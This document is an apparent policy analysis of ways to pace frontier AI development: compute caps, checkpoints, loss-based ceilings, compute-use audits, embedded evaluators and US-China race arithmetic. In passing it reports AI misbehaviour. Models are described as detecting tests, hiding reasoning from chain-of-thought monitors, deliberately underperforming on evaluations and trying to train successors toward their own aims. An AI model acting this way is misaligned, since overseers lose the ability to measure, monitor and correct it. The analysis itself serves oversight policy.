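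Methods of slowing development also differ in when they add time. AI Futures Project expects a constant compute cap to add most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A waiting period instead allows faster progress at first and slower progress later. Regulators could also tighten a cap as models improve, but they would need a trustworthy measure of capability.

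### Checkpoints that require safety evidence

A checkpoint takes effect only when a model reaches a specified level of capability. The developer must then show specified safety evidence before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments some companies have already made to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before they have suitable protections. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause related work, and that all of them resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

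Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or internal use as well as public release. His plan includes binding safety requirements that take effect when models reach certain capabilities, according to *Anthropic bremst*.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with him about whether checkpoints are the best method for now. Lifland says the group sees more promise in compute caps and cites its post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

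AI Futures Project had earlier viewed the idea more favorably. In its proposals for domestic regulation, limits based on assessed risk were its best guess at the ideal system. A company that catches a model trying to train its successor to serve the model's own aims needs to withdraw that model, and a general slowdown does not force it to. Unlike a compute cap, risk limits would also reward companies for choosing safer methods that cost more, such as algorithms that are ten times less efficient.

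Even then, the group thought that such a system would need more preparation and could go badly wrong. Assessors would have to be competent enough to quantify risks that nobody has measured, and firm enough to resist pressure from companies. A government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. By contrast, everyone can see whether a company has exceeded a 15% cap if auditors can check its use of compute.

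Regulators who limit risk by the month also need to limit the total, or a longer and apparently more cautious process could end up more dangerous. In its example, the group supposes that a full-speed explosion would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40%. With three frontier companies, the group calculates a limit of roughly 1% risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would create a total risk of 42% over 18 months, but 60% if the regulation stretched the explosion to 30 months.

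For now, the case against relying on checkpoints is stronger than the case for relying on them. A strict checkpoint would have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra when outside testers could not judge its safety, but nobody could have said what evidence would be enough to lift the block. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

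A checkpoint can also trigger another method, as in the conditional pacing that Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. This requires regulators to recognise danger, which is easier than certifying safety.

### Setting a ceiling on capability

A capability ceiling limits how capable a model may become, regardless of how its developer built it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the day of Amodei's second essay. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their ceiling would rise as people gained confidence in safety methods and as human abilities grew.

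To measure whether a model is under a ceiling, OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, is the average of −ln(p) over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 reduces that number to two.

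Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as a model's loss falls, though nobody can predict which ones. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and stay above it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has set neither the first limit nor a date for it.

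OpenAI admits that loss has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies test their models on different text, and reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence. A series of evenly spaced limits could therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

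Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in figures that IT之家 reports:

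| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss and capability also diverged in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

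Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat very easily. They could change how they train a model to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report. His third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He points to the faulty training environments that contributed to recent incidents at Anthropic.

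Anthropic's recent models give this last point some support. Larger pre-trained models did better on the company's automated tests for misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at detecting tests, so the larger ones may have behaved better only because they detected these.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The companies could agree on a common test text, but it would have to stay secret or models would train on it.

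OpenAI wants to limit pre-training because it threatens monitoring, and Kaplan concedes that part of its case. A stronger pre-trained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to.

Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

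Kaplan would combine measures of capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. He would also add embedded auditors and a waiting period. A company could cheat on these measures too, by training a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project expects that auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

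Developers can still use loss to forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning begins. That makes it a reasonable early warning, but the limit itself should depend on what the finished model can do.

### Deciding when to resume

Every method needs a rule for loosening the brake, and the proposals differ greatly in how clear that rule is.

| Method | What would permit faster development |
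| --- | --- |
| Cautious intelligence explosion | People decide that they understand the early systems well enough to build some without the aversion |
| Pause | An end date, or a decision that replacement rules or safety work are ready |
| Compute cap | Regulators raise the permitted share or amount |
| Waiting period | The time runs out, unless an agency extends it |
| Checkpoint | The developer shows the required safety evidence |
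| Capability ceiling | Developers reach an agreed milestone, such as a better way to monitor models, and a new ceiling replaces the old one |

Anthropic's training delay shows the problem with a loosely defined pause. UA.News reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security progress was unsatisfactory by January. But the company alone decides what is satisfactory. The 14-day wait has a much clearer end, but it expires whether or not anybody has finished testing the model.

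A checkpoint or ceiling avoids that weakness, but the required evidence may never be found. Developers would then face a permanent halt or be strongly tempted to lower the standard. Amodei's version of the waiting period is a compromise, with a fixed minimum that an agency can extend if tests go badly. It would work best if the law stated which test results require an extension, so the agency would not have to invent a standard while a company waited to proceed.

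AI Futures Project would introduce the methods from easiest to hardest. The government would start with a pause if dangerous capabilities seemed close, then replace it with either compute requirements or a limit on the models that may assist research. Limits on assessed risk would come last, once assessors had enough practice to enforce them. In the meantime, the group recommends trial runs, starting with a requirement that companies spend 5% to 20% of their compute on safety research.

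## Checking that a slowdown is real

When a company announces a slowdown, outsiders can see which models it releases but not what it is training or how it uses its chips. For example, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it postponed. A company that cannot check its rivals' promises has less reason to keep its own, and a cap that nobody can check restrains only honest companies. Governments have the same problem checking each other's promises, and they have much less access.

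### Publishing how a company uses its compute

Larsen and Dean propose "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and an independent auditor checks the figures. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also covers the code, the data and any AI agents that started the job or that the job started.
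2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, possible mistakes and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
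4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. These figures are slightly higher than the 64% and 19% that go directly to research, apparently because they also include the compute used for customer conversations that the company later trains on.

The choice of common unit can greatly change the result. Suppose a company does its capabilities research on 10,000 new chips and everything else on 90,000 old ones. If every chip counts equally, the research takes 10% of the company's compute. If each new chip does as much as three old ones, the research takes 25%. Companies would therefore have to publish their conversion rates.

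Outsiders can check the random sample themselves. The more compute a project uses, the more likely the sample is to include it. If 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the figure were 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but drawing a new sample every two weeks would soon turn one up. Readers would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was mislabelled.

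Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures where misreporting would have serious consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. Executives could still lie, staff could hide work from executives, and a company could follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a strong reason to make sure they are right.

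The log could also help enforce a waiting period. It would record which model each internal agent used and which research jobs the agent launched, so an auditor could look for jobs launched by a model still in its waiting period. Larsen and Dean hope companies will adopt the system before any law requires it, because lawmakers could then build on a tested process.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

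An auditor can count chip-hours fairly precisely, but deciding what the hours were for takes judgement. For example, removing loopholes from training tasks stops a model from learning to cheat, but it also makes the model more capable, because the model has to learn to do the tasks properly.

The purpose of a project can also change after the job has finished. A tool that one team built to find out why a model gives dishonest answers might help another team find out why it gives wrong ones. The log would record the experiment's code and data, but not how somebody used the result a month later.

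Counting all such work as capabilities research, as Larsen and Dean propose, makes relabelling harder. But safety projects with useful side effects must then compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15% of compute, and a company under commercial pressure may cut the safety projects first. A narrower definition would protect them but give the company more room to present capabilities research as safety work. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot use the compute outside the cap to improve capabilities much. That aim is sensible, but it requires somebody to predict how useful a piece of research will be.

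Privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no transcripts of their conversations. For those customers, the log would record how much text a model processed but not what the text was about.

### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The headline figure does not come with a denominator, and with a 15% cap the denominator makes a large difference:

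| If the 6% is a share of | Possible true share when a company reports 15% | Advantage from the extra compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the company's compute | 21% | About 3 months |
| The 85% that the company reports as other uses | 20% | About 2.5 months |
| The 15% that it reports as capabilities research | 15.9% | About 2 weeks |

The last column gives the time an honest company would need to reach the same amount of research compute through growth alone, if its total compute quadruples every year as in the earlier example of a cap.

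The first reading seems the most natural, since the disclosure expresses everything as a share of total compute. Under it, a company could have 40% more research compute than the cap allows. That is still less than a third of the 66% it started with, so the cap would slow it considerably. But to be sure that no company exceeded 15%, a regulator would have to set the reported limit at 9%, and honest companies would lose two-fifths of their allowance because others might cheat.

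The pause that AI Futures Project suggests would be easier to check than a cap, because any training would violate it and nobody would have to decide what the training was for.

### Evaluators inside the company

Employees often know what a project is for when it is unclear from the logs. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside inspector with roughly an employee's access to the company, can ask them.

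Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One important difference is that bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators.

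In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

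METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An intermediate tier would give evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and let them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

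Companies agreed to these freedoms only after some negotiation. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies' main worry was that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals.

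Money is another possible source of influence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, which includes not holding shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A consultancy with many clients does not depend on one client's fee, but it still has a reason to keep that client happy.

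### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations to examine parts of its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

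| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the two sides have not settled the terms of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
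| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of the four assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function. This is a serious gap for verifying a slowdown, because a promise to slow down would be one of those commitments.

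Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

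OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the company can also ask assessors to delay publication.

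Delaying a disclosure can matter as much as redacting it. If a company exceeds a cap in January and the public doesn't learn of it until June, the company may already have used the forbidden research to build its next model.

### Measuring the pace directly

A company could stay within a compute cap and still accelerate by finding better algorithms, so someone also has to measure progress itself. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows that outsiders can attempt this, but also that the public may have to take much of the result on trust.

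Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

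The facts that best show how fast a company is moving are often the ones that would help its rivals catch up. Within one country, a reasonable compromise is a trusted evaluator who sees everything and publishes only a conclusion. This is much harder to arrange between two governments, since each would have to trust the same evaluator with its secrets.

### Counting chips and data centres from outside

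*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that the political feasibility of an international agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. A state needs to know whether another country's declared data centres are being used as their owners say, and whether that country has any undeclared ones.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute is a good thing to monitor because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have large amounts. It says that verifying how much compute there is and how its owners allocate it is possible now or in the near future.

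Large data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling equipment need about 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could compel the owners of any data centres that are found to hand over logs. But electricity use reveals little about what the chips are doing, because training a new model and serving customers can use similar amounts of power.

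### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Training a frontier model requires chips in many racks to exchange huge amounts of data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with cables that carry about 100 megabytes per second.

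A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes. The fast cable could move it in five seconds, but the slow one would take over five and a half hours. A training run repeats transfers of that size many times. Agents that serve customers mostly produce text, which a slow cable could still carry at tens of thousands of pages per second. People could also still train smaller models within a single rack.

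Other checks are less ready:

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring the amount and allocation of compute | How much a country has and what its owners use it for | Possible now or soon |
| Slow cables between racks | That the racks are not jointly training a frontier model | Uses ordinary equipment, but inspectors must make sure nobody reconnects the fast cables |
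| Erasing memory | That no partly trained model remains on a rack | Doubtful, because inspectors would have to erase over 99.99% of the memory |
| Proofs of work or memory | That declared tasks fully occupy a machine | Probably practical, but nobody has yet demonstrated a robust version |
| Chips that certify their own use | What a chip has done, without revealing secret details | Still in research and pilot projects |

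Chips that certify their own use are the most attractive long-term option because they could make it easier to check how compute is used without exposing secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that certain compute is running finished models rather than training new ones. It describes the field as still developing basic components and pilot systems. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up the development of such technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

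In the meantime, countries would have to rely more on inspections, which can also be used for spying. *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that most needed inspections.

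The article argues that advances in AI will not simply remove this problem, because better analysis would help inspectors both find violations and infer unrelated secrets from the same data. Each side might then restrict what the other could see, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

### Research on small amounts of compute

An AI agreement might cover large training runs but leave out small-scale research on algorithms, which is the hardest part of AI development to detect. A thousand chips need only about 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a large office building. The research may produce only a few pages of code or an idea that a researcher can memorize. Inspectors who find the chips still have to work out whether an experiment was meant to improve AI.

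Better algorithms also make hidden chips more useful over time. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, leaving 10,000 unaccounted for. A training run that needs 100,000 chips is far too large to run on those 10,000. But if algorithms triple training efficiency every year, the country could train an equally capable model on 10,000 chips after just over two years. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore become less effective each year, and lowering the limit would mean inspecting many more sites.

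Automated researchers need compute too, so a large hidden workforce of AI agents would be easier to find than a few human researchers. But running those agents looks similar to serving customers. Proof that a data centre is not training models would not rule out thousands of agents inside it designing better training methods, and slow network connections would hardly hinder them because they communicate in text. To find them, inspectors might have to read the text that models in the data centre produce, which would expose customers' conversations and state secrets.

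How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are enough to improve frontier models, which is unresolved. If useful experiments have to be full-scale, as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests, inspectors who watch large data centres will see most of them. If Davidson is right that researchers can learn much of what they need from small models, a country could comply with every limit on large training runs while preparing a much more efficient run.

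## Slowing down while rival countries race

An old political objection to slowing AI development is that someone worse will build advanced AI first. It came up when Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point. He wrote in a footnote that, from the US government's standpoint, AI more intelligent than any human would be risky, but a Chinese version would be far riskier. He added that an arms race might begin once people grasped what was at stake.

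80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

The objection makes two claims: that the rival will not slow down, and that the rival's AI would be worse. The second matters more than it may seem. Suppose a front-runner that races is certain to win but runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. Slowing down halves that risk but gives the rival a chance q of winning. Let h be the expected harm if the rival wins, on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe. Slowing down is then better when

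q < 0.1 ÷ (h − 0.1)

Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (h = 1) should accept at most an 11% chance of losing the race. If the rival also runs a 20% risk of catastrophe, and its victory without one would be half as bad, h is 0.6 and the limit rises to 20%. Someone who cares only about catastrophe has an h of 0.2 and should slow down unless the rival is certain to win. A superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten everyone, whichever country built it, so the objection is strongest for people who mainly fear the rival's power.

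### How long a lead lasts

In his first essay on pacing, which Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Simple arithmetic shows what this means. Let L be the lead in months, and let f and g be the speeds of the front-runner and the rival as fractions of today's pace. The gap closes by g − f months every month, so the lead lasts

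L ÷ (g − f) months

A front-runner with a nine-month lead that slows to half speed stays ahead for 18 months if its rival continues at full speed. If the rival learns from the front-runner's models and therefore slows to 80% of full speed, the front-runner stays ahead for 30 months.

The front-runner still makes nine months' worth of progress in those 18 months, so it reaches that level of capability only nine months later than it would have by racing.

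| Front-runner's speed | Rival's speed | Months until the rival catches up | Months of delay gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a pause) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| 0 (a pause) | 0.6 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 75 | 15 |

Against a rival that never slows, the delay always equals the lead, as Amodei says, and a gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period. The lower half of the table assumes that the rival slows by 40% as much as the leader does. If that share is d, a lead of L gives a delay of L ÷ (1 − d), which is 15 months here.

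The formula assumes that the rival keeps the same speed as it catches up with and passes the front-runner. A rival that depends on copying will run out of things to copy as it catches up, so a front-runner could lose most of its lead without falling behind. But if an intelligence explosion has begun, each month of lead represents a larger difference in capability than it does today.

### How far ahead the United States is

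Nine months is close to current estimates of how far Chinese models trail the American frontier. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI finds an average lag of about seven months, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap would probably be wider if Chinese companies had to work alone. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies make up about half of it through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one.

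ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader, because distillation is only one way to follow. A company a few months behind can also buy training exercises after their price has fallen, read about techniques that rivals have already tested, or steal secrets.

Anthropic traced 151 million exchanges with its models to a single copying campaign by Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and long tasks. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation groundless.

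American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers obtain 90% to 99% less data as a result. But a developer who uses a model to write software still sees the code it writes and the actions it takes, and both are useful for training.

Stopping distillation would lengthen America's lead, perhaps to 13 or 14 months, but it would also remove the main reason an American slowdown would also slow China. In the arithmetic above, a nine-month lead with 40% of the slowdown passed on to China gives 15 months of delay, slightly more than a 14-month lead with none passed on. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies is worthwhile even without an agreement, since it would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

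### Whether a compute advantage makes pacing affordable

Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, October 2026) gives the most direct answer to the race objection. It argues that America's real advantage over China is its lead of several years in compute, rather than its research lead of a few months. Pacing, as Parrack defines it, uses up some of the research lead but leaves the compute in place.

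Parrack puts American compute at about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same level of capability. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

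In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 19%, which divides its research compute by 3.4. By Parrack's figures, an American company could make that cut and still do research about as fast as a Chinese company that kept its share at 64%.

Compute also determines how many AI workers a country can run. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and China used half of its unit for research, the United States could use the same amount for research and have 8.5 units left. That would be 17 times what China had left for running AI in the economy, the armed forces and cyberdefence.

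Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to improve security. Without better security, China could erase a lead almost immediately by stealing a model.

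IFP's estimate supports a more cautious version of the argument. It converts 16 times the compute into a fixed lead of 13 months, or about three months for each doubling. A company that gave up three-quarters of its research compute would therefore lose about six and a half months, then progress at its old pace. If research speed depended on compute as strongly as Parrack suggests, the American lead should have grown steadily. It was still about six months in late 2026, almost two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek first alarmed American investors, although copying may have hidden a real difference in research speed. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably lose a chunk of its lead, but not all of it, if compute were restricted.

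Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that China will centralise its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one company can train models nearly as large as America's. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a Chinese project with one unit. If ten companies split it, each would have slightly less than the Chinese project. The nine-to-one ratio is therefore reassuring only if American compute stays fairly concentrated or companies can combine it in an emergency.

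Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. If an American company's compute advantage over its counterpart fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, its advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. This is probably the most serious of the three problems, because a country that has used up its lead in capability has little advantage left besides compute.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident. With research 1.9 times as fast as China's, it could recover from being three months behind in a little over three months. Even with equally capable models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers. But the recovery estimate assumes that the United States notices in time and that China's better models have not already sped up Chinese research. The AI Futures Project proposes reducing the danger by linking American rules to China's conduct. The limit on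 risk would tighten if China adopted similar rules and relax if China accelerated.

### Export controls

American export controls help preserve the US lead over China in compute, because China makes far fewer advanced chips than it needs. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Such access had let Chinese companies use chips they could not import.

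Anthropic wants the government to tighten controls further and disrupt distillation. It argues that a secure American lead would also offer the best chance of engaging China on safety. IFP likewise recommends extending the lead to give the United States more time.

Qian doubts that the United States would ever use any lead it gained over China to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large the lead had to be before they would feel comfortable slowing down, none had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up or even winning. If people demand a larger lead each time the lead grows, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against slowing down. A government could avoid this by deciding in advance how many months of lead are enough and who will measure the lead.

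Controls also make an agreement harder to reach, because Beijing sees the measures that give the United States room to slow down safely as a way to keep China behind. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Chinese views of a joint slowdown

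The race objection assumes that China is racing towards superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disputed this before a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Chan (2026), Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services rather than to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg did so before the Senate.

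That is a good reason to distrust the companies' account of Chinese motives, but the problem remains. Chinese companies are building models a few months behind the frontier, whatever their government's main goal is, and the government could change its goal if it saw an intelligence explosion begin.

The Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A slowdown that froze both countries where they stand would be such a measure.

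Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is a detailed Chinese response to Anthropic's June essay. It questions whether anyone could verify a pause, since companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and notes that leading American companies increasingly work on classified military networks. It adds that models might pass through several generations while governments negotiated. It also questions the essay's timing, because Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public three days before publishing it. Several of these points also appear in American criticism of a pause, so they aren't evidence of a distinctly Chinese hostility to the idea.

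Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. But after meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. His call leaves room for safety talks, though it is not an offer to slow development.

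### Three plans for restraining more than one country

The main international plans differ in how much trust they require. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a deal between rivals who inspect each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty.

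| | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement | Deterrence by sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms | Slower, mutually audited development | A halt to large training runs and to research towards superintelligence | No state makes a bid for AI dominance |
| Why a state would take part | It gains time, access to research and assurance about its rival | It fears extinction more than it values its lead | It expects its rivals to attack its project |
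| Response to cheating | Audits expose it early | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage |
| Main criticism | The terms that attract China would repel Washington | It asks for sacrifices that no government is ready to make | A misjudged attack could start a war |

#### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under their deal, each government regulates its own companies and lets the other check the results. The deal would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

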